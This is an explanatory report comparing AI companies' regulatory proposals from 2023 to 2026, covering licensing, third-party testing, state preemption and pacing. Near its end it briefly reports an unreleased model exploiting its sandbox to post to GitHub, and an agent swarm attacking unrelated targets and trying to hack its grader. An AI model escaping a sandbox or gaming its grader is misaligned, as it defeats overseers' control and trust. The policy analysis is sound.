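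Someone who thinks the largest danger is a hostile state with the best AI can reasonably put the US lead ahead of domestic rules. But opponents of regulation can use the same argument against almost any rule, because almost any rule slows somebody down. In 2015 Altman did not expect "a little bit of regulation" to cancel the US lead, but in 2024 he wrote that continued leadership was "far from guaranteed".

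### Anthropic's case for publishing safety policies

Anthropic still wanted binding rules that autumn, though lighter ones than Amodei had described to the Senate. In its October 2024 post *The case for targeted regulation*, the company urged governments to act within eighteen months, or by about April 2026.

Anthropic based the deadline on how fast models were improving. In October 2023, Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real coding tasks. A year later, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49%. On the hardest section of GPQA, a science test, the best score rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Anthropic thought models were still only slightly more helpful for chemical or biological weapons than existing software and internet tools, but that the difference was growing quickly.

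Anthropic wanted a simple law that made developers publish a safety framework, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and it wanted some way to verify both. Ensuring that the frameworks were good was harder. Anthropic admitted that with transparency alone "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". It was "uncertain about the exact mechanism" for preventing this, but regulators might name the dangers that a framework must address, set standards for it, or compare companies' frameworks and hold the worst to account.

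If that mechanism let regulators set standards for when a company must hold a model back, the law would come close to the mandatory tests Amodei requested in July 2023. If it only let them compare frameworks, the main consequence for a company with a poor one would be embarrassment. Anthropic said it was not committed to any particular version, which made it easier for the company to find allies but also made it harder to tell which versions it would reject.

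In a June 2026 essay, Amodei looked back on the dilemma of those years. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, but a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. A disclosure law is a sensible response because it gives regulators some of the information they would need to write a stricter rule, but it does not help much unless someone writes that rule in time.

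Anthropic also disagreed with Google's preference for regulating uses. People can use the same chatbot to summarise a document, write code or, in principle, prepare an attack, so legislators cannot list the uses in advance. Training the underlying model takes chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the model is the easiest thing to track. Anthropic preferred a federal law, with state laws as a "backstop" if Congress was too slow, and accepted that a federal law could later preempt them.

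### Four answers to the White House

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on an AI Action Plan. President Trump had just ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance" US dominance in AI, and the companies wrote their responses to suit him. OpenAI (2025) put the president's words at the top of its letter. Google complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Anthropic (2025) also wrote of American dominance, but gave several pages to testing and security.

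The table's information on Microsoft's position comes from Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* and Meyer's *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (2025). The "diffusion rule" was a January 2025 Biden administration regulation that sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced US chips most of them could import.

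| | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Preempt rules on frontier model security for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | Preempt state laws that affect frontier models | No request reported | No request |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted work as fair use | Protect fair use and exceptions for text and data mining | Open publicly funded data for AI training | No request |
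| Export controls | Keep the three tiers but move many more countries into the top one | Reduce the burden on US cloud companies | Enlarge the top tier; enforce the rule that top chips go only to certified data centres | Tighten the diffusion rule; restrict Nvidia's H20 chip |
| Testing | Voluntary, with federal agencies | Voluntary, with results that other countries accept | Support NIST | Build government capacity now; require tests if evidence shows critical risks |
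| Energy | A national programme of power lines and pipelines; faster permits | Reform of permits and transmission | Faster federal permits; a modern grid | 50 extra gigawatts for AI by 2027; faster permits |

OpenAI proposed that companies of any size could work with the Commerce Department "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", and the government would learn about their models and test them. In return, the companies would get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, on the incentive: "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

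Meyer noticed that OpenAI and most of its rivals had already promised the Biden administration that they would let the government test their models, so the government would be protecting companies from state law in return for something they had already agreed to do. Companies can drop a voluntary promise, though, and the risk of losing legal protection would give them a reason to keep cooperating. But OpenAI did not say what a participant had to do to keep the protection, or what would happen if a test went badly.

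The scope was also unclear. OpenAI justified preemption by citing 781 AI-related state bills that year, but it described protection only from state rules on frontier model security, such as California's SB 1047. Most of the bills dealt with other subjects, so preemption would not have affected them. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

Google asked for preemption without offering a partnership in exchange. It supported voluntary government evaluations and proposed that only a developer's "home government" should need to test its models, with other countries accepting the result. If Britain wanted to examine a new Gemini model before its release there, for example, it would rely on the American evaluation. That would spare Google duplicate tests, and US agencies know things about nuclear and biological weapons that few others do. But it would leave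 the British public dependent on an American evaluation that Google could decline. Google also said that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model, and that governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on model development.

Anthropic was the only one of the four to raise compulsory testing. It said developers "should be required to test their systems" if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical risks to national security, but the government first had to be able to gather and weigh that evidence. Anthropic gave two reasons to act quickly. Its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown "concerning improvements" at supporting parts of biological weapons work, and DeepSeek's R1, a free Chinese model, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making such weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 itself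 was dangerous in this way, but a more capable model with equally weak safeguards could be.

But Anthropic had softened its position too. In October it wanted a law requiring companies to publish their safety policies, but by March it was asking the administration to find ways to "encourage" them to share more.

The companies' positions on export controls fit their businesses closely. Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing abroad, and both wanted fewer limits on where they could do it. Microsoft wanted to confine the best chips to certified data centres, which recalls the data-centre licence in its 2023 blueprint and would suit a company able to get certified. Anthropic sold no chips and ran no cloud business. Most countries could then order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $40 million worth, without review. Anthropic wanted the government to lower that limit because smugglers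 could split a large purchase into small ones. Its proposals would have cost its investors Amazon and Google some sales, so self-interest explains less of Anthropic's position than it first seems to.

On copyright, OpenAI claimed that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". US courts were then deciding whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, and neither the Action Plan nor an executive order could change the Copyright Act. Meta, whose filing became public in April, still wanted an executive order on the question, according to PYMNTS. Meta also opposed restrictions on open models and complained about the cost of differing state rules.

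The companies agreed most about energy. Anthropic expected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would require about five gigawatts of power. OpenAI complained that a transmission line could take ten years or more, and suggested using the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority for gas turbines and transformers. One of the few duties OpenAI wanted to place on AI companies was to give public universities computing power.

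### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, almost two years after his first Senate testimony. In 2023 he had proposed an agency that could issue a licence and "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). When Senator Ted Cruz asked in 2025 how harmful it would be if the United States created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI", Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

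Cruz's question was loaded, and a person could oppose heavy-handed approval while favouring a light version. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no, "some policy is good", but added that he had become more afraid of rules going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He never described a lighter approval process, despite having several chances to do so. Asked whether NIST needed to set standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses said yes. According to Tech Policy Press' transcript, he told Cruz at the end that "one federal approach focused on light touch" sounded great.

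Altman's prepared statement is better evidence, because he was not answering a senator's question. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) asked for chips, energy and data centres, but did not ask for licences or mandatory tests. He also wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

The licence Altman asked for in 2023 was meant for systems on the way to AGI. By his own account, such systems were now much closer, yet he had stopped asking for the licence. He may have changed his mind about regulators, as he told Schatz. That would explain the testimony, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only future models needed a licence.

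Brad Smith of Microsoft, who had still backed licensing in September 2023, agreed with Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels". But he was less categorical than Altman, saying near the end of the hearing that federal leadership on product safety and "pre-release reviews" would help the industry grow.

### Amodei's op-ed and the transparency framework

Cruz had also asked the witnesses about a ten-year "learning period" for state AI rules. That month the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such rules, and on 5 June Amodei attacked the moratorium in the *New York Times* as too blunt. He argued that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, so nobody could say what laws would be needed in ten, and that Congress was proposing to block state rules with no federal plan to replace them.

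Amodei sympathised with the worry about fifty different state laws. He proposed a national transparency standard instead, which would require frontier developers to publish how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do about them before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies, but Amodei wanted a law because their incentives to keep doing so might weaken as models grew more powerful. He accepted that the standard could supersede state laws once it existed, but he opposed preemption without a replacement.

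Anthropic turned the idea into a framework for legislation in July. It would cover only the largest developers, with suggested cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital. Each developer would have to publish a "secure development framework" covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as harm from models acting on their own. It would also have to publish a system card with each new model, describing tests and safeguards. The law would prohibit lying about compliance and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic did not want the government to prescribe the tests, because evaluation methods could go out of date within months.

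When the White House released its Action Plan later in July, Anthropic welcomed the plan's measures on energy and federal testing. The company's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said export controls and transparency standards were still "crucial next steps". In September, Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's transparency bill, SB 53, rather than wait for federal action.

### OpenAI and Anthropic on the six questions, mid-2025

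The OpenAI column describes the March submission because Altman's testimony added little detail. The Anthropic column describes the July framework, but the position on preemption comes from Amodei's op-ed.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | US AI companies that choose to join | The largest frontier developers, by revenue or spending |
| What triggers the rule? | A company's decision to take part | Reaching the cut-off; for system cards, the release of a model |
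| What must be done? | Share information and cooperate on tests, with the details left open | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish test results; protect whistleblowers |
| Who decides? | The Commerce Department runs the partnership, but a company can decline | The company sets its own standards; an attorney general can take it to court |
| What happens on failure? | No penalty named | Civil penalties, after a chance to correct the violation |
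| Which laws are displaced? | State rules on frontier model security, for participants | None at first; a federal standard could supersede state laws |

Only Anthropic's version would penalize companies that don't comply, and neither version would have let an official stop a release. If a company's tests showed that its new model gave a novice serious help with a pathogen, the model would fail under Amodei's 2023 proposal and stay unreleased. Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, the company would have to publish the finding and describe its safeguards. Releasing the model would break the law if the company had promised in its own framework to hold such a model back. If it had promised nothing so specific, an attorney general would have much less basis to act. OpenAI's plan was voluntary, so the company might never have joined.

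Disclosure could still change what the company does, because customers, insurers, journalists and legislators deciding whether the law was strong enough would read the finding. These pressures work better on a company with a reputation to lose than on one that is behind and desperate to catch up, though the latter is roughly the kind of company a safety law most needs to reach.

### Stronger warnings in 2026

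In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay on what could go wrong as AI becomes more capable than people. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, assessed its policy advice as a possible guide for state and federal lawmakers. Amodei's warnings, which included models turning on their developers, mass unemployment and AI-enabled dictatorship, were much starker than anything in Anthropic's filings to the White House. His first legal remedy was the same as in 2025: legislators should begin with transparency, learn from what companies disclosed, and write stricter rules when there was firmer evidence of a specific danger.

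Amodei did change his position on one point, saying that the time for targeted legislation on biological weapons might be near because companies had learned more about the risk and about what the law could reasonably require of them. He continued to press for chip export controls, and dismissed the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI as untenable. In October 2024, Anthropic had given governments eighteen months to act, and fifteen had now passed. California and New York had passed transparency laws, but Congress had not.

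At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, Altman said that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI, and that it should be able to respond quickly as circumstances changed. He also said that regulation and safeguards were urgently needed. He had made a similar case in 2023, when he told senators that "to be effective we do need something global", according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. In New Delhi he did not repeat the specific powers that OpenAI's superintelligence post had listed, and he put more weight on the danger of one company or one country controlling the technology. That concern is in tension with the 2024 op-ed's call to preserve an American lead.

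OpenAI's April 2026 paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", revived more of the domestic half of the 2023 plan, but not the licence. OpenAI wanted CAISI to help develop standards for auditing frontier models, and suggested that a few of the most capable models might eventually need audits before and after release. As in 2023, smaller developers and weaker models would be exempt from the heavier requirements.

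Most of the paper was about the economy, and this was largely new. OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the gains from AI, a shift in taxation from wages towards capital, and trials of a 32-hour week without loss of pay. A year earlier, its tax advice to the government had been to offer credits for building AI infrastructure. OpenAI also discussed how governments and companies might contain a dangerous model that had already spread too widely to be recalled. Neither a licence nor a published safety framework would solve that problem after the fact. OpenAI offered these ideas as a starting point for discussion, with no draft bill and most questions of enforcement left open.

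## Who may stop a model's release: the proposals of June and July 2026

Within six weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all called for outsiders to test frontier models, but they disagreed on what should happen to a model that fails. OpenAI made two such proposals, one for the United States and one for the world. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed on third-party testing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

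### OpenAI's mandatory test

On 2 June, OpenAI published the first of these proposals, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law. OpenAI wanted Congress to copy the common elements of the transparency laws that legislators in California, New York and Illinois had approved, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Developers would have to evaluate severe risks, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, secure unreleased weights and protect whistleblowers. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", but states could still legislate on other matters, such as youth protection and electricity.

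The federal test goes beyond anything in the state laws. It would come about in this order:

1. Congress makes CAISI permanent and gives it funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers.
2. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the law requires the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release.
3. CAISI examines the model's capabilities and safeguards, and recommends changes, within a statutory deadline.
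4. The company decides whether to release the model. It publishes what CAISI found and how it responded.
5. If CAISI misses the deadline, the company may release the model without penalty.

OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role was "not to approve or block deployments". The blueprint brings back the compulsory test that Altman proposed in 2023, but not his proposal that an agency be able to stop a developer. OpenAI explained that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise and not "a single institutional gatekeeper". That is a good reason to let others test the model too, but it doesn't explain why CAISI shouldn't be able to act on a bad result.

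Two other provisions would apply outside the release process. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine powerful models that companies use internally, and would track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Federal agencies would also have to avoid frontier systems that had not "undergone a recognized safety evaluation". A model with terrible results would apparently still qualify, because this wording doesn't require it to pass.

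### Anthropic and the power to block a release

Eight days later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or reverse a model's release if tests showed unacceptable risk, a sanction that OpenAI had left out. Amodei now thought the risks had arrived and transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if they are badly designed. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI system, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

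The tester could be a government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The private option resembles Dean Ball's proposal for competing certifiers, except that developers could not opt out.

Anthropic (2026) published the details the same day as its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In 2025 Anthropic had suggested a revenue cut-off of around $100 million, so the new version would exempt some mid-sized companies.

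Covered developers would publish a safety framework, a system card with each significantly more capable model, and a risk report every six months. The risk report would include models used internally if they were substantially riskier than the public ones. Developers would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, work with the most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. Anthropic expected companies to look for the most lenient evaluator and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

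On blocking, the framework is softer than the essay. Amodei wrote that releases "should be blocked or reversed" if models did not meet high safety standards. Anthropic set out a range of "possible approaches" and added that legislators could begin with a lighter one. In the approach it describes, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
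- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. To guard against abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court for each of these remedies. Congress could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk.

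The timing also differs from aviation, where the FAA certifies a new airliner design before passengers fly on it. Anthropic's evaluator would review the company's latest six-monthly report, and the framework doesn't clearly require that review to finish before a launch. As written, the framework would make it easier for the government to restrict a dangerous model after release, or to hold back the company's next one, than to stop the first release.

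Anthropic was also much warier of federal preemption of state law than OpenAI was. It would accept preemption only alongside a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, and only for the functions that the regime took over. Under its proposal, complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

### Altman's international forum

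Altman's second proposal came out of the G7 summit in France, where AI executives had lunch with heads of government on 17 June. Days earlier, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters he hoped common standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access" to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

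Altman set out the idea in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, and the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published the piece in Arabic as *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (Altman, 2026). He proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others, which would set safety standards and publish impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. Countries would become members by following the forum's rules. Companies in member countries would undergo periodic audits and certification and get dependable access to advanced systems in return. Altman warned that without global standards, the only option left would be harsh restrictions, perhaps imposed by each country alone.

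The international authority OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have inspected systems and restricted their deployment. The 2026 version relies on countries wanting access to American models, so it works best on countries with no good alternative. American leverage was already shrinking. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

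It is even less clear how the forum would restrain the companies that make the models. Altman wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against unsafe racing, according to the English text quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). But OpenAI does not need anyone's permission to use its own model, so national law would have to restrain it, rather than the threat of losing access. SiliconANGLE added that inspection would be harder than for aircraft or enrichment plants, because outsiders can barely see into the data centres where companies train frontier models.

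Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) pointed to two precedents from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, blacklists countries that ignore its standards. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Either method could help enforce the standards of Altman's forum, though a blacklist would hurt a country with strong models of its own much less than a country without them.

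### Hassabis and a FINRA for AI

On 14 July Demis Hassabis published the last of the four proposals, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggested that the United States set up a standards body like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, which the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. AI companies would probably provide most of the funding. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

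The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The body would keep updating the benchmarks, so they would not go out of date as a fixed compute threshold does. At first, companies would voluntarily share Frontier-class models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the law would require all such models, including foreign and open-weight ones, to pass them before deployment in the US market. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

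The tests would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Companies would help write the first tests. Later the body would develop secret ones, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. In a serious enough situation, it might coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

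Requiring a model to pass before release is far stricter than anything in Google's earlier filings, and Google had opposed this kind of regulatory checkpoint the year before. Hassabis wrote in his own name, so Google may not have adopted his position.

But he didn't say who would decide that the tests were ready. If the companies had a large say, they would be choosing when their own obligation began. The review period of "up to 30 days" also has no minimum, so a company that handed over its model the day before launch would have cooperated. Kahn described the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger rule.

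Hassabis wanted the body to be operating within months, ideally "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Altman and Musk called the proposal thoughtful. Less than a week later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An order could probably have set up the voluntary stage, but keeping a model off the US market would most likely take an act of Congress.

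### The four proposals on the six questions

The Anthropic column follows the framework, because it is more detailed than Amodei's essay.

| Question | OpenAI, 2 June | Anthropic, 10 June | Altman, 1 July | Hassabis, 14 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of the most capable models | Developers above 10<sup>25</sup> operations that also pass a revenue or spending cut-off | Countries that join, and companies in them | Any developer, US or foreign, whose model passes benchmark thresholds |
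| What triggers the rule? | Public release, once CAISI is ready; audits come yearly | Passing the cut-offs; risk reports come every six months | Membership; audits are periodic | Release of a frontier-class model |
| What must be done? | Undergo a CAISI evaluation; publish the findings and a response | Test for four risks, publish the results, admit an independent evaluator | Keep the forum's rules; undergo audits and certification | At first, share the model voluntarily; later, pass the tests |
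| Who decides? | CAISI evaluates; the company decides on release | The evaluator assesses; an agency or court acts | The forum sets standards; the auditor is not named | The standards body |
| What happens on failure? | No block; liability for severe harm | Fines, a ban on further models, limits on deployed ones | Presumably loss of access to advanced systems | Nothing at first; later, no deployment in the US |
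| Which laws are displaced? | State laws on the same frontier risks | None without an equally strong federal law, and then only where the two overlap | None named | None named |

### A model that fails a cyber test

Suppose a US company is two weeks from launching a closed model. An outside tester finds that the model, working alone, can break into the kind of control system that many water utilities use, and that the model's safeguards are easy to get around. The company thinks the test was unrealistic and wants to launch on schedule.

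Under OpenAI's blueprint, only the company could stop the launch. CAISI would recommend fixes, and the company would publish them along with its reasons for rejecting any. Publicly rejecting a fix would be embarrassing, and some large customers might wait to adopt the model. The company could also be liable if attackers later used the model to poison a city's water. If CAISI had too few staff to finish by its deadline, the company could launch without any official findings to respond to.

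Amodei's essay would let the government intervene before a model's release. Under Anthropic's framework, the government's power would depend on which options Congress chose. An agency with strong powers could restrict a model as soon as it read the evaluator's report, while one with weak powers would have to sue. The model might then stay available until a judge ruled, unless Congress had allowed temporary orders for imminent catastrophic risks. If Congress had adopted the safeguard that Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act when its own experts were alarmed but the evaluator was satisfied.

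In his op-ed, Altman does not propose giving anyone the power to halt a release. The forum he describes might refuse to certify a company, but its audits would be periodic and might not happen near a launch.

Under Hassabis's plan, the effect of a failed test would depend mostly on when it happened. In the voluntary stage, the company could ignore the result or decline to submit the model to the body at all. In the mandatory stage, a failed test would keep the model off the US market before anyone there had used it. On paper, this is the firmest block in any of the four documents with a worked-out procedure, although the company could still launch abroad. Axios summarised Amodei's plan as a power to block releases "from Day 1" and Hassabis's as a voluntary start. That describes Amodei's essay fairly, but Anthropic's framework is less definite about stopping a first release than the mandatory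 stage of Hassabis's plan.

A remedy after release would do little for an open-weight model, since nobody can recall the copies. Requiring models to pass a test before release would work for US developers, but it would do much less to stop a foreign company from publishing its weights on a server abroad, where Americans could download them too.

A model can also cause trouble before anyone plans to release it. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had been testing an unreleased model in a sandbox (a computing environment cut off from the open internet) when the model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox so that it could post a result on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Kahn reported that OpenAI then paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards. A test shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent this. OpenAI's periodic assessments and Anthropic's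 risk reports would cover internal models, but an inspector who visits once or twice a year is unlikely to be there when such an incident happens.

### Preemption before the tests exist

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's design came from Khan (2026), who reviewed it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan's main concern in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which takes its title from the blueprint, was that state laws could be gone before the federal system replacing them could function. Congress can preempt state laws with a sentence that takes effect at once. The federal system needs tests for loss of control and recursive self-improvement, which nobody yet knows how to measure, and qualified auditors, of whom there are very few. Khan thought it would take years to develop both.

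OpenAI's blueprint offers a partial answer by calling for preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". Congress could also copy much of the state law. Khan agreed that the transparency rules were nearly ready to use and that Congress could adopt the definitions and penalties in California's SB 53 wherever the requirements overlap. If Congress did so on the day it preempted SB 53, Californians would lose little, and only the new federal duties would take effect later.

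The danger is therefore narrower than the loss of all regulation, but Congress might still preempt state rules immediately and leave an agency to write the federal duties later. Courts might also read "the same frontier safety risks" broadly enough to remove state rules that Congress had never copied. OpenAI's wording doesn't prevent either outcome. It delays the CAISI test until CAISI is ready without also delaying preemption. A clause postponing preemption until CAISI had completed a few evaluations would remove most of the danger. Anthropic's condition for preemption is stricter about what the federal law must contain, but it also depends on what Congress enacts and not on whether the system is working.

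Khan's second objection was to the deadline. The rule would be weakest when several companies released models at once, because CAISI would then be most likely to miss the deadline. A draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year. Khan expected CAISI to be shorter of experts, whom AI companies can pay far more, than of computing power. There is a good argument for some deadline, because without one an understaffed agency could block a model by not getting around to it. Khan proposed a time-limited extension instead, which would give CAISI more time without letting it delay forever.

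She also questioned the need for a new industry of private assessors. Governments use certified private assessors when they have too many products to inspect themselves, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could evaluate the developers' models directly, perhaps sooner, and the companies would not be paying their own examiners.

OpenAI defended its overall approach in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane argued that states lack the classified systems and technical experts needed to judge national security risks, and that differing state laws would divert developers' resources from safety. This is a strong argument for federal testing but a weaker one for switching off state disclosure rules, which require no classified information. Lehane also wrote that a stronger CAISI could help prevent harm "before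 it occurs", and not just assign responsibility afterwards. But under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could prevent harm only if the company took its advice.

### Objections to an industry-funded regulator

Critics of Hassabis's plan started with FINRA's record. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said FINRA's fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one periodically than to comply properly. Kahn also cited an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but its analysis used public records of complaints and regulatory events.

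An AI body might find it harder to stay independent than FINRA does. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. The AI body would depend on a handful of companies for its money and for access to the models it was supposed to test. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compared this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but they can acquire conflicts of interest of their own.

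Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and his co-authors warned that testing frontier models, unlike FINRA's examinations of stockbrokers, could produce military secrets. A test might reveal a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign spies. They wanted the government to decide, before the first classified finding appeared, who would see which findings.

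Nguyen and colleagues did not reject the idea, though. They proposed separating the work into three parts. AI companies would not fund the work of deciding what counts as safe, but they would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Multiyear agreements would tie funding to model access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Today companies usually grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

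Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, accepted the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Hassabis would make the system mandatory once the tests were robust enough, but he set no date. A company that disliked the tests could therefore keep arguing that they were not yet robust enough, and that argument would often be reasonable because the science of testing is immature.

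The main argument for an industry-funded body is that a government regulator has problems of its own. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reported that the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. An agency whose leaders are chosen this way might also treat companies according to their standing with the White House. Gadinis (2026) preferred independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, also thought an industry body would be better than direct government control.

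This objection applies to the other American proposals too. OpenAI's depends on CAISI, though a hostile CAISI could do only limited damage without the power to block releases. Anthropic's would give an agency much more power, so it includes rules on equal treatment and fast court review. Industry funding alone would not keep politics out of Hassabis's proposed body either. In the version the White House was considering, the SEC would have overseen it, and the president appoints the SEC's commissioners.

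## Limits on the pace and level of capability: September to December 2026

The proposals of June and July mostly dealt with models companies had already built. But testing a finished model does not slow down work on the next one. If AI systems speed up that work, testers get less time with each new model and may eventually face abilities nobody knows how to test for. In September, company leaders began to propose limits on how fast capability may grow and on the level it may reach before safety work catches up.

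### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though they would not stop training and progress would still seem fast. This was a considerable change from January, when he had dismissed substantially slowing AI as untenable.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The economic damage was minimal,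 but he worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. How far it got would also depend on defenders, who would have better models by then too.

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believed even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is good for alignment research but weaker for everything else. In July 2023 Amodei himself told the Senate that nobody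 yet knew how to test models well, and a slower pace would have left more time to find out.

His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
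3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. The other two steps depend on them, because a rival cannot see from outside whether a company is holding back. Embedded evaluators would also be more likely to notice an accident during training than the evaluators in Anthropic's June framework, who would review a report every six months.

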